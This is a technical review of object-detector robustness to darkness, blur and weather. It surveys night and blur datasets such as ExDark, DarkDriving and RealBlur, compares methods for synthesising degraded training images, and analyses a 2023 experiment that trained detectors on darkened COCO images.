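The top three all use detectors descended from DETR, which is further reason to doubt that the design is fragile. DINOv3 scores slightly higher on COCO-O than on COCO, but bad weather may still lower its accuracy. The two datasets contain different images, and COCO-O may be easier for a model that recognises drawings. None of these models has a separate weather score.

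Synthetic degradation still harms DINOv3. In *GramLoop*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector on the 15 synthetic perturbations of COCO-C and measured an average of 54.9, almost 11 points below its clean score. In their run on COCO-O it scored 66.3, about the same as its clean score, whereas the older Faster R-CNN lost about half its score on both tests. A likely reason is that a model can learn from more examples to recognise a painting or a snow-covered car, which is unfamiliar but sharp, while more examples help less with blur and noise because these destroy detail.

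Results for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, fit this explanation. With the DINOv3 backbone, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 1 point from artificial brightening, 7 from motion blur, 8 from defocus blur and 20 from zoom blur. The method they tested repeats part of the backbone's computation for each image. It raised detection scores by only 0.25 points on COCO-O and 0.09 on COCO-C, and nearly doubled the running time.

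More ordinary detectors have not closed the gap. In *ContextShift* (2026), five modern detectors all lose between 49.6 and 50.8 percent of their COCO score on COCO-O. Detectors with similar COCO-O losses can still respond quite differently to a change in conditions. When the experimenters changed the context of objects in a controlled way, missed objects rose by 23.5 percent for one detector and 71.8 percent for another.

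*Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports weather scores for newer detectors. The study runs each detector several times with random parts switched off to see how much the results vary. This lowers the scores on clean images, so the figures below are useful for comparing conditions but don't show the detectors at their best. They come from the dropout variant, which switches off individual values inside the network.

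| Detector | COCO AP | Weather AP | Share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 16.8 | 62 |
| YOLOv8x | 49.9 | 41.3 | 83 |
| RT-DETRx | 44.9 | 39.3 | 88 |

The two newer detectors lost 9 and 6 points in bad weather, far less than they lost on cartoons, sketches and tattoos, but their confidence hardly changed. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the class predictions are, rose on the weather images by 38 percent for Faster R-CNN, 9 percent for YOLOv8x and less than 1 percent for RT-DETRx. The Faster R-CNN figure is not strictly comparable because it uses a different entropy formula. A car that relied on a drop in RT-DETRx's confidence as the signal to slow down would get almost no warning in such weather.

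### Low-light scores on ExDark

COCO-O has no darkness domain, so most real low-light scores come from ExDark. These scores usually measure how well a detector performs after training on dark images, not how much accuracy it loses when it is first tested on them. In *FRBNet*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) took two COCO-trained detectors, YOLOv3 and TOOD, trained them further on ExDark, and tested them on other ExDark images. YOLOv3 reached an mAP of 71.0 and TOOD 72.5.

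Sun and colleagues then added a module that compares the colour channels of an image. When light dims evenly, red and green fall by the same factor, so their ratio carries information about the object rather than the lighting. Street lamps and headlights change this ratio by adding local highlights of their own colour, so the module also filters out gradual changes across the image, which mostly come from lighting. The module raised YOLOv3 to 74.9 and TOOD to 75.4.

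Brightening the images before detection worked less well. Of four enhancement methods in the same comparison, three lowered YOLOv3's score to between 68.2 and 68.5, and the fourth raised it by 0.3. An image that looks better to a person can be worse for a detector, perhaps because the enhancement smooths away texture or adds false detail.

### Why day and night test sets differ in content

Measuring the effect of darkness requires comparing night scores with daytime scores. ExDark has no daytime counterpart. BDD100K has both day and night images, but they come from different drives and differ in more than lighting. At night, drivers use different roads, more cars are parked, and shops close.

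A detector can score lower on a night set than on a daytime set because the scenes differ, even if darkness has no effect. Suppose it finds 90 percent of nearby cars and 50 percent of distant ones in any light. If three quarters of the cars in the daytime set are nearby, it finds 80 percent overall. If only half of those in the night set are nearby, it finds 70 percent. The 10-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of distant cars. An easier set of night scenes can also hide a real loss.

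Annotation also differs, because people draw boxes only around the objects they can make out, and in a very dark image they will overlook some. A detector isn't penalised for missing a pedestrian the annotator also missed, so the darkest parts of a night scene may hardly count towards the score.

Earlier datasets that match day and night images each have a limitation. Indoor collections such as LOL contain photos of a still scene at different exposures, a method that doesn't work for moving traffic. Dark Zurich pairs driving images by GPS position, but the match is accurate only to within metres and the moving objects differ. The simulated dataset SHIFT can pair images perfectly, but its night images are synthetic.

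### DarkDriving: the same road by day and night

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DarkDriving*, made 9,538 pairs of real day and night images that match to within centimetres. They worked on a closed 69-acre test field at Chang'an University in China, where they could park cars in fixed positions and control the street lamps. The pairs cover six types of road and twelve kinds of lighting, including no street lamps and oncoming high beams.

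A human driver cannot follow exactly the same line twice, so an automated car did the driving:

1. A person drove each route once, at about 9 miles per hour, while the car recorded its position, direction and speed.
2. The car then followed the recorded route by itself, once by day and once by night. It found its position by matching laser scans of its surroundings to a detailed 3D map of the field.
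3. For each daytime image, software searched the night run for the image taken from the nearest position, and rejected the pair if the two were more than 5 centimetres apart.
4. Four people checked the 13,811 pairs that remained. They removed those with larger errors and those in which a person or vehicle appeared in only one of the images.

Wang and colleagues outlined the cars in the images by hand. They then tested two versions of YOLOv11 on the night images, one with its usual COCO training and one trained further on daytime images from the test field. They also tried brightening the night images first with several enhancement methods. The table gives AP50 for cars.

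| Night images | COCO training only | Further training on daytime images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31.6 | 16.6 |
| Enhanced with CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| Enhanced with EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| Enhanced with LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Enhanced with Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| Enhanced with LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| Enhanced with SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Further training on daytime images almost halved the detector's night score, from 31.6 to 16.6. Those images showed the same roads and parked cars as the night test, so unfamiliar scenes can't explain the drop. The detector seems to have become too specialised in how those cars look in daylight. Adapting a detector to a new site with daytime images alone can therefore make it worse at night.

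SNR-Aware was the only enhancement method that helped the detector trained only on COCO, raising its score by 4.7 points. Retinexformer made the night images much more similar, pixel by pixel, to their daytime partners, but the detector's score dropped to 17.3. As on ExDark, making images look better did not necessarily improve detection.

The rise from 16.6 to 55.0 with SNR-Aware probably overstates the benefit. SNR-Aware was trained on DarkDriving's own day and night pairs, and Wang and colleagues split each drive at random into training and test images, so a test image can show the same parked car as a training image taken a moment earlier. Gains were smaller on nuScenes, a separate dataset recorded on public roads, where the task was to locate objects in three dimensions. After some adjustment on artificially darkened nuScenes images, SNR-Aware raised average precision from 13.4 to 14.8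 for a camera-only detector and from 43.5 to 48.1 for one that also uses radar.

Running the same detector on both halves of such day and night pairs would show how much darkness lowers its score. Wang and colleagues report no daytime score for YOLOv11, so the drop on these roads remains unknown, though anyone with access to the dataset could measure it.

Even then, the answer would apply only to a narrow setting. All the images come from one site and one camera, and cars are the only labelled class, with about 1.4 boxes per pair. Pedestrians and cyclists, who are harder to find at night, are not labelled. The other vehicles stand still, and the camera car drives at 9 miles per hour, partly to avoid motion blur. The pairs are therefore good for isolating the effect of darkness, but not for testing the mix of darkness and blur on ordinary roads.

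### Real blurred images

Real blur has no equivalent of ExDark. Researchers have collected real blurred photographs, but mainly to develop software that sharpens them or marks the blurred areas. Several overviews describe these collections, including *Assessing the Role of Datasets in the Generalization of Motion Deblurring Methods* (2022) and *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026). *BOCCHI* (Chen, 2026) adds photographs taken with cameras from five manufacturers.

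| Dataset | Size | Source of the blur | What comes with each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoPro | 3,214 pairs | averaged video frames | sharp frame |
| Köhler | 48 images | robot moving a camera in front of posters | sharp image |
| RealBlur | (not compared here) | real exposures in low light | matching sharp photograph |
| Lai | 100 images | real exposures | nothing |
| RWBI | over 3,000 images | real exposures, hand-held | nothing |
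| CUHK | 1,000 images | motion and defocus | outline of the blurred area |
| BOCCHI | 633 images | real exposures | outline of the blurred area |

None of them comes with boxes around objects, so they can't test a detector as they stand. GoPro's blur is also only partly real, because it comes from averaging consecutive frames of real movement, filmed at 240 frames per second, to imitate a long exposure. According to the 2026 overview, sharpening software trained on GoPro fails on real blur, and many of GoPro's "sharp" frames are slightly blurred.

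*Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) replaces the missing boxes with the output of DetectoRS, a very accurate detector at the time. It treats that output as the correct answer for GoPro, RealBlur and a similar video dataset called REDS, so the score measures agreement with DetectoRS. If DetectoRS misses a cyclist, a detector that finds the cyclist loses points.

Blur also makes it unclear what the correct box is. A car that moves during the exposure leaves a streak, and an annotator could outline the car at the start, middle or end of its movement, or outline the whole streak. The 2020 study includes a version of its test with boxes enlarged to cover everywhere the object has been. The enlarged boxes might be more useful for a robot that must avoid moving objects, but a detector trained on tight boxes would score poorly against them, especially at the stricter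 overlap thresholds in COCO AP.

RealBlur comes closest to being suitable for testing detectors. Its camera system takes a blurred and a sharp photograph of the same scene at the same moment, so annotators could draw boxes on the sharp image and reuse them on the blurred one. This would provide a test for blur comparable to DarkDriving's for darkness, although RealBlur covers only low light and one camera system.

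### Evidence from vehicles on the road

Real crashes can reflect more than a detector's performance. Wang and colleagues motivate their dataset with the death of a pedestrian struck at night by an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018, and they describe the crash as a failure to detect her. But the press release they cite, from the US National Transportation Safety Board, is headlined "Inadequate safety culture contributed to Uber automated test vehicle crash". The investigators examined how the company ran its tests as well as what its software recognised.

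Whether a car hits a pedestrian depends on much more than the detector. Many automated cars also carry radar or laser sensors, which work in the dark. Other software has to track the pedestrian between images, predict their path and decide to brake, and a human supervisor may step in. Speed also matters, because a car that starts braking hard (at 7 metres per second squared) half a second after detecting someone needs about 9 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour, but about 28 metres from 60. If the detector finds a pedestrian 20 metres away, only the slower car stops in time.

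Crash statistics also don't isolate the detector's role. Wang and colleagues cite a fatality rate 18 percent higher at night than by day, but that figure describes road traffic in general, where tired or drunk drivers and emptier, faster roads also contribute. To isolate the detector's role, investigators would need the camera images from before each crash and a record of what the detector found in them and when.

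## How synthetic darkness and blur are made for training

Programs that darken or blur training images range from crude to physically detailed. The simplest multiply every pixel by a number. The most detailed estimate what the sensor recorded, remove most of the light, add sensor noise and process the picture again. Real night photographs have noise, tinted light and bright lamps as well as dark pixels, and a detector can learn about these from altered images only if the images include them.

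### Multiplying the pixels

*AugLy* (2022) presents a free library of over 100 augmentations for images, audio, video and text. They imitate what people do to files online, such as adding an emoji or taking a screenshot, and were not designed to model a camera. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues, 2023) still uses the library to approximate natural perturbations, with brightness factors of 3 and 0.2.

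AugLy works on images in the format of Pillow, a widely used Python image library. In Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance*, the brightness operator blends the image with a completely black one, in proportions that depend on the factor $f$. Since black is zero, this amounts to multiplying each pixel value $x$ by $f$. The documentation of MMCV, another image library, has the same operation as a formula. Values beyond the allowed range end up at its limit, according to the Pillow tutorial *ImageChops blend*, so for an ordinary 8-bit picture the result is

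$$y = \min(255,\ f x)$$

| Original value | Factor 3 | Factor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 4 |
| 85 | 255 | 17 |
| 100 | 255 | 20 |
| 180 | 255 | 36 |
| 255 | 255 | 51 |

Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above 85, or two thirds of the range, into 255. A grey coat with a value of 100 then disappears against a wall with a value of 180 because both turn white, much as they would in an overexposed photo.

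Multiplying by 0.2 does much less harm. The coat and the wall become 20 and 36, so the wall is still 1.8 times as bright as the coat and the edge between them stays in the same place. Multiplying the dark picture by 5 restores each pixel to within 4 levels of its original value. Noise shrinks along with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio barely changes. This may explain why all four detectors that Premakumara and colleagues tested lost less accuracy from the darkening than from the brightening.

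The factors are also more extreme than they look, because cameras store brightness on a curve, roughly the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2. Tripling a stored value therefore corresponds to about 11 times as much light, and multiplying it by 0.2 corresponds to 3 percent of the light. A real exposure with 3 percent of the light would have about one-sixth the signal-to-noise ratio, even before counting readout noise.

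Multiplying pixel values by 0.2 also makes lamps too dark. No pixel can exceed 51 out of 255, whereas a street lamp in a real night photograph is often pure white.

### Removing photons and adding noise

To add realistic noise, software has to work with electrons instead of finished pixel values. Pais and colleagues describe a RAW pixel value as

$$y = g x + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the number of electrons the pixel collected, $g$ is the gain, $b$ is the value the camera records in total darkness, and $\varepsilon$ is readout noise. The count $x$ follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at random. Its variance equals its mean, $N$. Readout noise follows a Gaussian distribution. If its standard deviation is $\sigma$ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

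$$\text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + \sigma^2}}$$

A pixel that collects 1,000 electrons on average, with readout noise of 2 electrons, has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000/√1,004, or about 32. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 10 electrons and the ratio drops to 10/√14, or about 2.7. Dividing the original value by 100 would also give 10, but the ratio would stay near 32 because the noise would be divided by 100 too.

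Pais and colleagues darken RAW photographs by thinning, or discarding electrons at random. If the original electron count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N$ and each electron is kept with probability $k$, the remaining count is also Poisson, with mean $kN$, so the shot noise matches that of a shorter exposure. They then convert the electrons back into digital values and can raise the gain. Thinning brought a person detector's scores closer to its scores on real dark images than plain scaling of the electron counts did.

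Thinning requires RAW files and the camera's gain and noise figures. Most detection datasets, including COCO, consist of finished pictures.

### Reconstructing the RAW image first

Cui, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection*, get around this by running the ISP backwards. Their pipeline starts with a finished picture, with values between 0 and 1, and draws new random settings for each image:

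1. **Undo the tone curve**, which the camera uses to increase contrast: $x = \frac{1}{2} - \sin\left(\frac{1}{3}\arcsin(1-2y)\right)$.
2. **Undo the gamma curve** by raising each value to a power $\gamma$ between 2 and 3.5. The values are now roughly proportional to light.
3. **Convert the colours** from the standard colour space to a camera's own, with a mixture of the conversion matrices of four cameras.
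4. **Undo the white balance** by dividing red by 1.9 to 2.4 and blue by 1.5 to 1.9.
5. **Reduce the light and add noise.** Multiply every value by a light factor $k$ between 0.01 and 1, then add shot and readout noise.
6. **Process the picture again.** Add the rounding error of a 12-, 14- or 16-bit converter, then reapply the white balance, colour conversion and gamma curve.

The fifth step replaces each sensor value $x$ with

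$$z = kx + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ \delta_r^2 + \delta_s kx)$$

where $\delta_r^2$ is the variance of the readout noise and $\delta_s kx$ that of the shot noise. A Gaussian replaces the Poisson distribution, which is a good approximation except at very low counts. Anyone who reimplements the method should know that the paper prints $kx$ as the mean of the noise, which would add the signal twice. The light factor $k$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0.1, cut off at 0.01 and 1. Cui and colleagues list its spread of 0.08 as a standard deviation in a table but as a variance in the text, and the second reading would produce many more bright images.

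The constant $\delta_s$ is one divided by the number of electrons at full brightness. Its logarithm varies between −4 and −2, which in base 10 means from 10,000 electrons down to 100.

Suppose a mid-grey pixel has a stored value of 128, $\gamma$ is 2.2, and full brightness is 1,000 electrons. The first two steps turn 128 into a sensor value of about 0.22, or 220 electrons. A light factor of 0.1 leaves 22 electrons, give or take 4.7. Ignoring readout noise and colour conversion, the gamma curve then gives a pixel value of 45, give or take about 4. Multiplying the stored value by 0.35 would also give 45, but with no added noise.

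The reconstruction is a guess, since nobody knows which camera took a typical web photograph or how it was edited. Cui and colleagues leave out demosaicing, the step that fills in full colour from a sensor whose pixels each record only one colour, because web images come from too many sources to follow one exact procedure. The method also can't recover detail in areas that were already pure white. It treats the original as noise-free, so it adds new noise on top of any already there. The leftover noise is negligible when $k$ is 0.01, but at 0.5 it could raise the variance of the shot noise by half.

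Lamps remain a problem as well, because $k$ is a single number for the whole image. Sun and colleagues point out that synthetic methods struggle with street lamps, headlights, neon signs and uneven light. They describe a real low-light image as

$$I = D\,(1 + H)$$

where $D$ is the ordinary reflected light and $H$ is the relative strength of a local highlight, which varies from pixel to pixel and between colours. The darkening by Cui and colleagues changes $D$ but adds no $H$. Even this formula covers only mild highlights as Sun and colleagues use it, since they assume that $H$ is below 1, so a highlight at most doubles the brightness. Looking straight into a headlamp is far more extreme.

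The pipeline doesn't tint the scene either. Step 6 cancels the white-balance gains from step 4, so a white van stays white on average, whereas under sodium street lamps it would look orange. The gains still affect the noise, because red and blue are weaker when the noise is added, and step 6 then amplifies them along with the noise. This produces coloured speckle, which real dark photographs also have.

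### Training with bright and dark pairs

The simplest way to use synthetically darkened images is to train the detector on them like any others. Because each one has a bright original, researchers can also use the two together.

Cui and colleagues feed the original image and its darkened copy through the same backbone. One branch detects objects in the dark copy. Another compares the features of both images and estimates the settings used to darken the copy, such as the light factor and the gamma value. An extra term in the training loss keeps the features for the two tasks from interfering with each other.

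Du, Shi and Deng (2023), in *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, use the same darkening pipeline for a system called DAI-Net. It relies on Retinex theory, which treats an image $I$ as the product of reflectance $R$, a property of the surfaces, and illumination $L$:

$$I = R \cdot L$$

A red car has the same reflectance by day and by night. DAI-Net therefore has an extra branch that estimates reflectance from early backbone features, and training penalises differences between the estimates for the bright and dark versions of an image. During training, DAI-Net also rebuilds both versions by multiplying each reflectance estimate by the other version's illumination, then estimates reflectance again from the rebuilt images. If the first estimates were good, the second ones should match them. The extra branch is only needed in training, so it doesn't slow the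 finished detector.

Pairing each darkened image with its original seems to be important. A face detector that Du and colleagues trained directly on the darkened images did worse on real dark photographs than one trained on the originals.

### Blur kernels

Most synthetic blur is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The kernel $K$ holds the weights, which add up to 1:

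$$B(p) = \sum_q K(q)\, I(p - q)$$

The kernel is also the shape into which a single point of light spreads. Three kinds are common:

| Kernel | Weights | Imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | equal within radius $r$, zero outside | a lens out of focus |
| Gaussian | proportional to $e^{-\lvert q\rvert^2/2\sigma^2}$ | general softness |
| Motion path | share of the exposure spent at each offset | movement during the exposure |

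Steady movement across 5 pixels gives a motion kernel of five weights of 0.2. If the movement is sideways, it turns a sharp vertical edge between pixels of 0 and pixels of 100 into a ramp of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, but leaves a horizontal edge sharp. A Gaussian would soften both edges, so training only on Gaussian blur doesn't expose a detector to this difference. A shaking hand moves the camera along a curved path, and the kernel's weights are higher where the movement slows down.

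Convolution usually runs on the finished picture, although real blur happens before the sensor records anything. Three errors follow from this:

- **Brightness.** Averaging stored values is not the same as averaging light. Half black and half white gives a stored value of 128, but half the light at full white would have a stored value of about 186.
- **Lamps.** Suppose a small headlamp is 20 times as bright as the sensor's maximum and moves across 10 pixels. Each of those pixels still receives twice the maximum, so the photograph shows a white streak. In a finished picture the lamp is only 255, and blurring it leaves a streak of about 26, which is almost black.
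- **Noise.** The sensor adds noise after the lens and the movement have blurred the light. Blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, which is the opposite of what happens at night.

A better order would be to reconstruct the sensor values, blur them, reduce the light, add noise and then run the ISP. This would still not recover the true brightness of a lamp that is pure white in the original image.

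### Why one kernel per image is not enough

A single kernel blurs everything equally, as if the whole scene were at the same distance. When a real camera moves, near objects shift more in the image than distant ones. If a camera slides 10 centimetres sideways during an exposure, and 1 metre spans 100 pixels at a distance of 10 metres, a pedestrian 5 metres away smears across 20 pixels and one 50 metres away across only 2. Defocus also varies with distance.

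Moving objects need their own blur kernels, because a cyclist passing a fixed security camera is blurred while the wall behind is not. Cameras also tend to use longer exposures in dim light, which increases motion blur. Software that chooses blur length and brightness independently will therefore produce combinations that a real camera rarely would, such as a street at noon with the blur of a long night exposure.

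Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, make blur vary with distance. To simulate defocus, their software divides the scene into layers by depth, chooses one region to keep in focus, blurs each layer according to its distance from that region and blends the layers. To simulate camera movement, it turns the image into a 3D point cloud and renders the view from several positions along a path. Another program fills in areas that the original photograph didn't show. Averaging these views blurs the foreground more than the background.

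Both methods require the distance to each part of the scene. For photographs without this information, such as those in COCO, Kar and colleagues estimate it with a network called MiDaS. An error in the estimate can put part of an object on the wrong layer. Using depth adds a modest amount of computing time. On one graphics card, depth-aware defocus took 0.87 seconds for 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus. The motion blur method keeps the scene still during the simulated exposure, so it doesn't produce a blurred cyclist in front of a sharp wall.

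The same collection has more realistic lighting. Its low-light operator lowers the pixel values and adds Poisson-Gaussian noise. Other operators use the 3D program Blender to place new lamps in the scene, with shadows that fall in the right places. These operators require a complete 3D model, so they can't be applied to COCO photographs. Kar and colleagues worked mainly with indoor scans and with networks that estimate depth and surface orientation, so their experiments provide little evidence about detectors on dark streets.

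### Style transfer and mixing

Some methods vary the look of training images without simulating a camera, in the hope that the detector will rely less on colour and texture and more on shape. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review many of these methods in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*.

Style transfer gives one picture the look of another. A common technique, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), passes both through a network and adjusts the features of the content image, one channel at a time:

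$$\text{AdaIN}(x, s) = \sigma(s)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(s)$$

Here $x$ and $s$ are the same feature channel in the content and style images, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over the whole image. If a channel has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the content image, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in the style image, a value of 9 becomes 2. A second network turns the adjusted features back into an image. Methods of this kind restyle photographs as paintings.

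If the style image is a night photograph, the copy should become darker and take on the colour of the street lamps. It won't have new lamps in sensible places, because a mean and a standard deviation contain no information about position.

Other methods change these statistics inside the detector during training, without producing an image. MixStyle blends the statistics of two training images, and pAdaIN swaps them. Both can only recombine styles already in the training set, which is a weakness if all the training images are well lit. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an alternative that creates new styles by multiplying the statistics by random factors around 1. It worked best in the first few layers of the backbone.

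A related approach uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. The phase of the waves carries most of the image's structure, while their amplitude carries more of its overall look. Mixing the amplitudes of two images while keeping the phase of one changes that image's appearance but leaves its objects in place, so its bounding boxes still fit.

AugMix, originally a method for classifiers, combines several altered versions of the same image:

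$$x_\text{mix} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i A_i(x)$$

Each $A_i$ is a short chain of random operations, such as reducing the number of colours, and the weights $w_i$ and $m$ are also random. Training also encourages the network to give similar answers for the original image and the mixtures. The standard version leaves out brightness changes, blur and noise because the usual robustness tests include them, so any gain at night would have to come from general robustness. Some of the operations rotate or shift the image, which is harmless when training a classifier but would put faint copies of objects outside their boxes when training a detector.

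Detector training often uses mixup, which overlays two images and keeps the boxes of both, and mosaic, which arranges several images in a grid. Both methods add variety in objects and backgrounds but do not simulate darkness.

### Generated night scenes

Generative models can make changes that the previous methods can't, such as switching on headlights. Day-to-night translation typically learns from separate collections of day and night photographs, with no matching pairs. One network converts day images to night. A second learns to distinguish the results from real night photographs, and its feedback trains the first to produce more convincing images. A third converts the results back to day, and training penalises any difference from the original, which makes the first network less likely to lose objects. The night photographs have to be collected, but they don't need bounding boxes.

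Newer systems use diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, guided by text or another image. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe editing methods that change conditions in an existing image while preserving its layout. Other methods, including IC-Light and Neural Gaffer, are designed for relighting.

A recent example works in the opposite direction. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, adapted the image model FLUX.2-klein-4B to turn dark photographs into evenly lit ones before detection. During training, the software mixes a clean image $x_0$ with pure noise $x_1$:

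$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

The network learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$. To create a picture, it starts with noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps, guided by the dark photograph. Xu and colleagues trained only 0.8 percent of the weights, on pairs of rendered images with and without directional lighting. A detector trained and tested on relit ExDark images reached an AP50 of 87.1, compared with 76.6 for the best older enhancement method. In principle, reversing the pairs would produce a model that adds lighting to annotated daytime photographs.

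A generative model may add an unlabelled car, or make a pedestrian too dark to see while the bounding box remains, and the detector then learns from a wrong annotation. Generated images may also be too clean. Pais and colleagues note that most generative and computer-graphics methods don't fully model sensor noise, although developers could add it afterwards.

The table compares how well the methods imitate a night photograph. All except AugMix can make an image darker.

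| Method | Sensor noise | Lamp colours | Local lamps | Do the boxes still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel scaling | no | no | no | yes |
| Inverse ISP | yes | no | no | yes |
| New lamps in a 3D model | only if added | only if chosen | yes, with shadows | yes |
| AdaIN with a night style | not reliably | yes, over the whole image | no | mostly |
| AugMix | no | no | no | only without shifts and rotations |
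| Day-to-night translation | not reliably | yes | yes | not always |

### How strong, and how many

Every method also requires choosing how strongly to degrade the images. Premakumara and colleagues degraded test images by different amounts and found that detectors got clearly worse at a blur radius above 5, a brightness factor above 2 or a darkening factor below 0.2. Images chosen this way are hard for a detector, but they may not be as dark as the images it will process in use.

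Another option is to match the brightness of real dark photographs. Wang, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Diffusion-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Weakly-Supervised Low-Light Semantic Segmentation*, describe how the developers of RetinexNet adjusted the distribution of brightness in well-lit images to match that of public low-light datasets. This reproduces the overall darkness, but images with the same distribution of brightness can have very different noise. Wang, Zhang and Tang made their own training images by darkening PASCAL VOC photographs with a pipeline that also adds noise.

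Kar and colleagues set the strength of their depth-aware motion blur using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. At each of the five severities, this blur has the same average SSIM as ordinary motion blur. The two are therefore comparable, but neither corresponds to a particular exposure time or speed.

Cui and colleagues draw a new light factor for each image instead of using one fixed strength. Random strengths are a sensible default for a camera that works from dusk until midnight, and they make the detector less likely to learn to recognise one artificial level of darkness.

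The share of altered images matters too. Premakumara and colleagues compared training sets with 0, 20, 50 and 70 percent darkened images. AugLy can instead apply an operation with a set probability each time an image is loaded. The two methods can produce different training data even when the percentages match. If software darkens half the images once and saves them in place of the originals, the detector never trains on the bright versions of that half. If it darkens each image with a probability of 50 percent at every load, then over 20 passes through the dataset the detector trains on each scene about ten times bright and ten times dark.

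## The 2023 experiment with darkened training images and ExDark

Premakumara and colleagues tested whether a simple form of artificial darkening, multiplying every pixel by a constant, helps detectors on real dark photographs. They retrained four COCO-trained detectors on COCO images, varying the share that were darkened, and tested them on ExDark. Scores on ExDark rose by 13 to 25 points, and two of the detectors became almost as accurate on it as on COCO. The gains are very large for such a simple change, and part of them may come from the extra training rather than the darkening.

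### Losses on degraded COCO images

Two of the detectors are versions of DETR, one with a ResNet-101 backbone and one with the smaller ResNet-50. The others are YOLOv4, a one-stage detector from 2020, and YOLOv4-tiny, a much smaller version built for speed. Before retraining the detectors, Premakumara and colleagues used AugLy to degrade COCO images in four ways and measured each detector's mAP. The table shows the scores, with the points lost in brackets.

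| COCO images | DETR, ResNet-101 | DETR, ResNet-50 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.56 | 62.37 | 71.49 | 64.52 |
| Blurred (radius 5) | 67.26 (6.30) | 51.26 (11.11) | 63.37 (8.12) | 53.47 (11.05) |
| Brightened (factor 3) | 64.39 (9.17) | 47.89 (14.48) | 62.44 (9.05) | 51.04 (13.48) |
| Darkened (factor 0.2) | 69.02 (4.54) | 59.21 (3.16) | 68.21 (3.28) | 60.83 (3.69) |
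| Pixelated | 64.53 (9.03) | 48.52 (13.85) | 61.85 (9.64) | 50.25 (14.27) |

The published table gives the wrong brightening losses for two detectors. It lists 8.12 for YOLOv4 and 11.05 for YOLOv4-tiny, which are their blur losses. Subtracting the scores gives 9.05 and 13.48, so brightening lowered every detector's score more than blur did.

The smaller detector in each pair lost more accuracy from blur, brightening and pixelation, as weaker backbones did in other synthetic tests. Darkening reduced accuracy the least for all four detectors, probably because AugLy's version destroys little detail. Of the four, DETR with ResNet-101 lost the most from darkening but the least from blur and pixelation.

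Premakumara and colleagues say they aimed to find the optimal level of synthetic perturbation for training. However, they varied its strength only in the test images, which shows when a detector starts to fail but not which strength it should train on. For retraining, they varied the share of darkened images but did not state how dark those images were.

### Scores after retraining

For the main experiment, Premakumara and colleagues darkened 0, 20, 50 or 70 percent of the images in a COCO training set, then tested the detectors on COCO and ExDark. The gap in the table is the COCO score minus the ExDark score, and the gap reduction is how much smaller that gap is than in the 0 percent row.

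| Detector | Darkened share (%) | COCO mAP | ExDark mAP | Gap | Gap reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 0 | 73.56 | 51.85 | 21.71 | – |
| | 20 | 73.24 | 61.43 | 11.81 | 46 |
| | 50 | 75.23 | 70.56 | 4.67 | 78 |
| | 70 | 77.92 | 76.47 | 1.45 | 93 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 0 | 62.37 | 48.28 | 14.09 | – |
| | 20 | 64.76 | 58.59 | 6.17 | 56 |
| | 50 | 63.47 | 62.58 | 0.89 | 94 |
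| | 70 | 67.58 | 66.89 | 0.69 | 95 |
| YOLOv4 | 0 | 71.49 | 49.48 | 22.01 | – |
| | 20 | 68.78 | 60.45 | 8.33 | 62 |
| | 50 | 70.37 | 61.57 | 8.80 | 60 |
| | 70 | 72.45 | 62.45 | 10.00 | 55 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 0 | 64.52 | 32.45 | 32.07 | – |
| | 20 | 65.43 | 38.58 | 26.85 | 16 |
| | 50 | 67.84 | 42.59 | 25.25 | 21 |
| | 70 | 69.51 | 56.73 | 12.78 | 60 |

Each increase in the share of darkened training images raised every detector's ExDark score. The scores were still rising at 70 percent, the highest share tested, so the experiment did not find the best share. The detectors improved at very different rates. YOLOv4 gained 11 of its 13 points with the first 20 percent of darkened images and then almost levelled off, while YOLOv4-tiny gained 14 of its 24 points in the last step, from 50 to 70 percent.

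The gap between YOLOv4's COCO and ExDark scores shrank most when 20 percent of the training images were darkened, but its ExDark score was 2 points higher with 70 percent. At 20 percent, the gap narrowed because the COCO score fell by 2.7 points, while detection in the dark did not improve.

The two DETR models closed more of the gap than the two YOLO models. Their original training may be part of the reason. Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao (2020), in *YOLOv4*, describe random changes to brightness as a common augmentation for detectors, whereas Carion and colleagues trained DETR mainly with resizing and cropping. A detector that has never trained on darker copies has more to learn from them. But YOLOv4-tiny gained almost as many points on ExDark as DETR with ResNet-101, so this can explain only part of the difference.

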